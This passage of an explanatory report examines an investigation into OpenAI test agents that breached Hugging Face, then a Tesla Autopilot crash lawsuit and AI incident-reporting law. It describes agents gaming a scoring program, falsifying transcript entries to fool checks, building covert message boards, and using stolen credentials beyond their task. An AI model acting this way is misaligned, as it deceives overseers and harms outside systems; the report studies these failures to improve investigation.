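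Hugging Face refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A sandbox log can show which commands arrived without showing how many separate runs sent them. The damage is hard to judge from the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies for some technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face.

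### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%.

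For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. This time it included every ExploitGym run from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93. They could connect another six to an agent but not to a particular action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. They could not explain the remaining message.

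Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because one failure in 100 gives a 95% interval for the missing share of almost zero to about 5.4%. Their other estimate, that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, has an interval of about 86% to 97%. Both figures cover only the message board, so they don't show how much the researchers missed of what agents posted elsewhere or did without posting about it.

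The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website. Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at entry 100 and 15:00 at entry 160. Spacing the entries evenly puts entry 130 at 14:30. But if a single command at entry 110 took 40 of those 60 minutes, entry 130 would really have occurred at about 14:50.

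They checked the method against exact times for 20 actions and found it accurate in most cases. An error of 20 minutes makes little difference to an account of a four-day attack, but it can change which agent is credited with an idea. Three agents seem to have falsified entries in their transcripts before another agent told the rest about a way to do it. Those three agents may have discovered it independently, or the estimated times may be wrong.

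### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained entries that misreported a command or its result. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents wrote in their reasoning text that they wanted to fool a program they expected to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting an answer it had obtained improperly.

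A separate record that the agents could not access might have exposed these entries. A hash chain would not have, because it detects only later changes and the entries were false when they were written.

Many agents also aimed to change earlier entries, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one succeeded. They accept that a perfect falsification would leave no trace. However, they argue that agents rarely go straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, so the transcripts should contain some cases in between, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it depends on a search that was far from perfect. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries, and the later one overlooked a test by the agent that had started the message board.

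The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the system that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues think large-scale editing is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it, but the researchers had no transcripts from that day to check.

OpenAI's account differs on one point. The company says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, but neither report explains the difference.

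These falsifications don't cast much doubt on the main events, because Hugging Face's records came from a computer outside OpenAI and show the same intrusion. Claims that depend on one agent's transcript, such as whether it ran a particular command, are more doubtful.

### Why AI systems did most of the reading

A transcript of a million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many of the transcripts were several times longer, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Hugging Face also reports that it analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

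Wijk and colleagues searched the full collection 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. The model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up the context and wrote a summary. The researchers read selected passages to check the results, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

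Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two collections of transcripts. The search for agents that considered warning a human produced ten results, of which only three to six were real.

The wording of a search also affected its result. Under a strict definition, 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions, some of which included other ways of tampering with the scoring, gave about 50%. Either figure may be reasonable, but readers need the definition to interpret it.

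A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent's analysis had been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

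GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable source because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another might make the model more likely to do the same.

They had little choice, since people could not have read the material in six days. But future investigators could reduce the problem by giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model. They could also plant known cases of misconduct in the collection and count how many the analysis finds. Without a test like this, a search that finds no misconduct is weak evidence that there was none.

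### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI describes the goal in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main goal was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, because many had already decided that their tasks were impossible.

The evidence for this comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An analysis agent read them and found that 97 agents had expressed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives are often hard to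 separate.

Most of the agents seem to have had both aims, so the three accounts are more similar than they look. Hugging Face could not easily have used its logs to tell the aims apart, because an agent would download the same private files for either purpose. The transcripts are better evidence of an agent's aims, although reasoning text doesn't always reflect what produced an action.

Investigators can still infer something about intent from an agent's actions. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems was only a simulation. He took this as a sign that the agent was exploring cautiously and not trying to break things. The transcripts give his interpretation some support. In one, an agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it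 kept using the stolen credentials.

The transcripts also show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. An investigator with only the network logs could not have ruled out that the agents had misunderstood their instructions.

### Which causes anyone tested

Several conditions came together in this incident. The table separates what investigators observed from what they inferred, and shows whether anyone tested the connection.

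| Proposed cause | Observed | Inferred | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had solved | Agents cheated because they were stuck | No |
| Shared credentials | Agents used them to build an early message board | Sharing allowed separate agents to cooperate | Partly, when OpenAI removed them |
| Persistence | Agents allowed to work longer joined the board more often | Persistence led agents to break rules | Partly, by comparing effort settings |
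| Rewards in training | Some cheating earned rewards, and cheating became more common | Training taught the behaviour | No |
| Missed alerts | Staff let the test continue, and later resume | Stopping it would have prevented the intrusion | No |
| Missing safeguards | The agents ran without the protections in OpenAI's products | Those protections would have prevented most of the harm | Yes, after the incident |

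The evidence that impossible tasks led agents to look for a way out is strong but circumstantial. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But agents with hard tasks also tend to work longer, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same time limit and comparing how often they look for a way out.

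Shared credentials were not necessary for the July message board. OpenAI had given its agents a common login for an internal service that supplied software packages, and in May agents used it to leave notes for one another. OpenAI removed the login from new runs on 5 and 6 July and rebuilt the service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages through it. The more basic weakness was that supposedly isolated agents all used one service that did not keep its users apart. The earlier board may still have contributed indirectly to the July one, because OpenAI trained the experimental model while the earlier board existed.

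The evidence for persistence is somewhat better. OpenAI gave the agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do, and those with higher limits were more likely to join the board. Since OpenAI set the limits, this is closer to an experiment than the comparison between tasks is. It shows that longer runs carry more risk, but it doesn't show that training the model to be persistent made it more willing to break rules.

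Only OpenAI investigated the training. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the experimental model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied it instead and received a reward. In rare cases, agents also learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, became much more common.

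These trends fit the explanation that training rewarded the behaviour, but they don't prove it. A more capable model might cheat more often because it can find more ways to do so. A direct test would be to train a similar model without the flawed tasks and see whether it behaves better. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account.

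After the incident, OpenAI tested the safeguards that had been missing. It built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task, and found that the instructions and scaffolding from its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also ran a second model, which reviews risky actions, on transcripts from the incident, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it examined. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they concern prevention more than cause. As in the shutdown experiments, stopping a behaviour doesn't show that the tendency behind it has gone.

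### The alerts that staff misread

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool reported unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

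On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made the service unavailable, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, paused some tests and blocked the weakness the agents had used. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

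The logs contained the important facts, and some employees had read them. Staff treated the events as a repairable security fault in one service rather than a pattern of behaviour that might return in another form. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

It also claims that the reasoning-text monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the earlier alerts also reached people in time. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which is a more relevant change.

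According to OpenAI's own findings, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach happened repeatedly. Agents built message boards in May, June and July, and continued after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model used material left from the earlier break-in to regain control of the service. The breach may have required an unusual combination of conditions, but the repeated behaviour makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

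### Who set the limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. METR had earlier published a list of questions for such investigations, and six of the seven resemble questions on that list. Three of METR's topics were left for others: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were also outside the scope.

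These limits excluded much of what an investigator would need to identify a root cause. The resulting account describes in detail what the agents did and wrote, but includes little about why OpenAI had built such agents or why its staff let the test continue. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash would have been very different if Uber had been able to rule out questions about how it supervised its operators.

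OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, citing its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others. They had no access to the experimental model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they could not re-run it to test an explanation.

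Wijk and colleagues answer some of these concerns. They took no payment apart from computing credits, and they marked the places where OpenAI had removed something. They state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit a conflict, since a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their claims.

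Readers can take that admission into account. The history of the visits also supports the researchers' independence. After the second visit, they told OpenAI that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack and asked for more. OpenAI agreed, and the larger collection led them to the falsified entries. But OpenAI could have refused, and the published report would then have lacked one of its most important findings.

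### From one incident to a pattern

Wijk and colleagues' collection contains only agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, for example, about 6% joined the board. The collection can show what those agents had in common, but not how they differed from the rest. Even if most of them had impossible tasks, an investigator would still need to know how many agents with impossible tasks never looked for the board.

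Collections of incident reports, like crash investigations, leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI's review of past runs is more informative here because it includes uneventful ones. However, the review relied heavily on reasoning text, so it would tend to miss misconduct that the models didn't write about.

Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and they link to an incident report from the UK government's AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. These cases make it less likely that one model or one faulty service at OpenAI is the entire cause. To find out which conditions the cases share, investigators would need comparable records from each company, including the instructions, time limits, tools and the number of runs in which the agents stayed within their task.

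## Courts, reporting duties and access to the logs

Wijk and colleagues could only ask OpenAI for more records, whereas courts and some regulators can demand them. A court also has to decide who pays for the harm, which safety investigators can leave open.

In a US civil case against a manufacturer, the injured person generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. The causation requirement is close to the but-for test with a threshold of 50%. In the re-run example, the probability that the refund agent would not have failed without the misleading message was between 0.70 and 0.95, which would meet this requirement. Whether a product was defective depends instead on how safe it should have been, so software can be defective even when it does exactly what its designers intended.

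The defendant often holds the evidence on both points. In *When AVs crash, limited data access can impede investigations*, Levine, of the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, complains that crash investigators rely on the carmaker and its technology supplier for all the recorded data and for help interpreting it. The company may also say it has no data, as Tesla did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### The crash in Key Largo

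On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system steering. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts that the two sides later agreed on. Autopilot limited the car to 72 km/h on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 100 km/h. The car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

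The road ended at a T-junction. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo survived with severe injuries.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, and no reason was recorded. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

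### The collision snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla packs its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the file into an augmented video, which marks what the software detected and planned. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for this material in May 2023.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla received the snapshot on the night of the crash but later concluded that the car had never sent it. Tesla had found the forward camera's video and some diagnostic data. It then looked for the snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found neither, but a missing index entry doesn't prove that the file itself is missing.

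The plaintiffs discovered this from the car. In August 2024 they obtained its two control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. As Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. After the upload, the car had marked its copy of the snapshot for deletion, but nothing had overwritten the contents. Greentheonly found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot unit's memory, along with a message from Tesla's server confirming receipt. He then used the data to make an augmented video.

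### Chain of custody

Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. A court uses it to judge whether anyone could have changed the evidence. In this case, the weakest point was a visit to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash.

A Tesla lawyer had arranged for a police officer to bring in both control units. A technician copied data from the unit that runs the car's screen and told the officer that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the Autopilot unit had transmitted data that day. Switching the unit on could have started a software update and overwritten the deleted file.

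In 2024 Tesla proposed switching the unit on again, and greentheonly objected for the same reason. It is safer to copy the memory without starting the computer, record a hash of the copy and give each side its own duplicate. The hash would show whether anyone had altered the copy since 2024, but not what happened at the service centre in 2019.

### Penalties for withheld data

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in their favour on liability without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved. Tesla replied that it had searched honestly and at worst made a careless mistake.

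A court can impose such severe penalties only if it finds that the company acted wilfully or in bad faith, that this harmed the other side's case, and that a lighter penalty would not work. In April 2025 Bloom found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay what they had spent on recovering and analysing the data.

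Electrek (2025) describes Tesla's conduct as years of deception, which goes further than the judge did. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software manager testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's servers. The testimony is evidence that someone deleted the file, but it doesn't establish why.

If the snapshot had been permanently lost, a different federal rule would have applied. As another U.S. District Court explains, when a party loses electronic data that it had a duty to preserve and meant to deprive its opponent of them, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable or end the case in the opponent's favour. These penalties require proof of intent, so a company that loses data through careless record-keeping can be better off than one caught deliberately deleting a file.

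In a different fatal crash case, a Florida state judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two orders to produce documents, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had eventually handed over 123,000 pages, but the judge said their format made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs" (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

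### How much time the car and the driver had

The jury in the Benavides case saw the augmented video. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee had plenty of time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. The table converts the distances presented in evidence to times at 100 km/h.

| Event | Distance from the Tahoe or junction | Time left |
|---|---|---|
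| Junction visible to an attentive driver, as McGee acknowledged | At least 305 m | 11 s |
| Radar detects the parked Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 107 m | 3.8 s |
| Video shows the software detecting a vehicle | 52 m | 1.9 s |
| Video shows it detecting a pedestrian | 35 m | 1.3 s |

Both lawyers made a valid point. An attentive driver could easily have stopped. The car had much less time, since hard braking at 8 m/s² from that speed takes about 48 metres. Braking as soon as a vehicle appeared in the video would barely have prevented the collision. A warning at the radar's first detection could have worked if McGee had reacted within about two seconds. But radar also detects harmless stationary objects such as signs, so warning of every one would cause many false alarms.

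### What the judge let the experts say

A US federal judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, the expert must be qualified, use reliable methods and be able to help the jury. To assess reliability, judges can ask whether anyone has tested or peer-reviewed the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists accept it. They don't have to apply every criterion to every kind of expertise.

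Tesla tried to exclude Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer. The judge ruled separately on each of his opinions:

| Moore's opinion | Basis | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | Log of McGee's warnings, Moore's experience | Admitted |
| Autopilot should not have worked on that road | Owner's manual, Tesla's records, rival cars | Admitted |
| The car should have warned McGee or braked | Log data, augmented video | Admitted |
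| Tesla trained owners badly | No explanation of what training was missing | Excluded |
| Unfinished "beta" software was dangerous | No explanation of what "beta" meant | Excluded |

The first opinion depended on what would have happened if Autopilot had locked drivers out for longer. After three ignored warnings, it locked a driver out for the rest of the drive. The log showed that McGee had been locked out 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash, and that he usually got around it by parking briefly and restarting. Moore argued that a one-week lockout would either have disabled Autopilot that evening or taught McGee to pay attention. Tesla objected that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of every later one, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off.

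Bloom called this objection persuasive but admitted the opinion anyway, because the test requires reliability, not certainty. Moore had also talked to other Tesla owners about lockouts and called this an empirical study. Bloom didn't accept that description but let him rely on the conversations as experience. Compared with a controlled re-run, the opinion is weak evidence of what McGee would have done, but Bloom left the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

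Tesla also argued that its system was not designed to brake or give a warning in those circumstances. The judge replied that this was why Moore considered the design dangerous. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs could establish a defect by showing that the car was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect.

A claim can fail if the judge excludes the expert opinion that supports it. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Florida, described an earlier case over a fire in a crashed Tesla. The trial judge in that case excluded an expert's opinion that the walls of the battery cells were too thin, and without it the claim about the cell walls failed before trial.

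### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the other amounts as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $200 million in punitive damages. The total was about $243 million, most of which did not depend on Tesla's percentage of fault.

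In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it, and that the dispute over the snapshot had turned the jury against the company. The judge had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed the company knew its product was defective. Tesla's objection about the jury is serious, because losing a file after a crash doesn't change how dangerous the car was beforehand. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the dispute influenced the jury.

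In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the plaintiffs filed their answer in September. In November, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

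### What mandatory crash reports reveal

A lawsuit usually deals with one crash, years after it happened. To learn about crashes sooner, NHTSA has required companies to report them since 2021 under its Standing General Order, amended in June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if an automated or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or injured or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, companies must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed away.

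The 30-second rule is useful because Autopilot switched itself off just before the Key Largo crash. But it only shows that the system had recently been on. The public reports don't include the sensor log, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions its system was designed for. That last item was a central issue in the Benavides trial.

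Raw counts are also a bad way to rank companies. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million. The first has six times as many reports but less than a third of the crash rate. Companies learn about crashes in different ways, and a car that automatically sends data to its maker will produce more reports than one whose maker relies on customer complaints, even if both crash equally often. Several companies may report the same crash, and a crash counts even if another driver hit the car while it was waiting at a red light.

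A report is also only as complete and accurate as the company's account, and Cruise's filings were incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues more broadly that collecting reports isn't enough to learn from incidents. Investigators still need to reconstruct individual incidents, while reports are better suited to finding patterns worth investigating.

### Powers to investigate

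The NTSB can subpoena records, but it also depends on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, a manufacturer can send technical specialists to help collect and interpret evidence. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the NTSB decides the probable cause itself. The system gives investigators expertise they might not otherwise have, but it also lets the manufacturer see evidence early, while injured people can't. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules, as it did in 2018 when it removed Tesla from an investigation for prematurely releasing information about a crash.

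Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. They will be able to enter premises, demand information and take away equipment for testing. Their purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. The government plans to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

For AI developers, new laws mostly create duties to report:

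| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
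| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU dates reflect the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems, which also delayed the logging duties. The New York date is from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents.

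Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must investigate a serious incident, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. If the refund agent counted as high-risk, its provider would have to notify them before retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. The provider would not need their permission, so an authority that wanted the original system would have to act quickly or arrange for a copy.

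These laws can also miss incidents that investigators would learn from. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have to be reported.

### Proposals for investigating agents

After that intrusion, METR proposed that AI companies log every serious case of misconduct by their agents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases across four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

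METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts, interview staff, and be allowed to search the training data for similar incidents with an automated classifier. The most thorough investigations would include an ablation test, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This is a but-for test of the training, and Wijk and colleagues could not investigate the training. The ablation test would be expensive, and METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

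Ezell and colleagues group the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. For the refund agent, these would include the transcript, the model version and standing instructions, and a description of how the payment service and approval checker work. Ezell and colleagues also separate what a company should put in its incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask. This is sensible because a first report has to be quick and widely readable, while a full transcript may contain customers' private messages.

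### Blame, secrecy and access

Liability can discourage repairs as well as openness with investigators. Tesla later introduced a one-week lockout, and Bloom cited this against Tesla's claim that there was no evidence such a lockout would change drivers' behaviour. US law generally stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce add that the Benavides verdict could hold back innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an obvious interest in the answer, and one verdict can't show which effect is larger.

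The case does show that a lawsuit can uncover evidence. The plaintiffs had a financial reason to keep looking, and they recovered a snapshot that the police had not found in the five years they held the Autopilot unit. But most lawsuits don't get that far. The plaintiffs say Tesla offered them a confidential settlement, which could have kept the video from the public. Investigators who have legal powers but don't assign blame could publish such evidence whether or not anyone sued. Lawsuits and safety investigations therefore work best together, as long as companies can't use the investigation to keep raw logs out of court.

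Trade secrets and privacy are legitimate reasons to limit access to logs. But a court can largely protect both by restricting who sees the material, and a regulator can examine a log without publishing it. Neither reason justifies letting the company under suspicion choose which records investigators see.

Access to logs is harder to reconcile with security. Tesla has tightened its control over crash data since 2019, and greentheonly says he could not extract a snapshot from a car that crashed today. This protection makes it harder for thieves to read an owner's data, but it would also have left the Benavides plaintiffs dependent on Tesla's search of its own servers.
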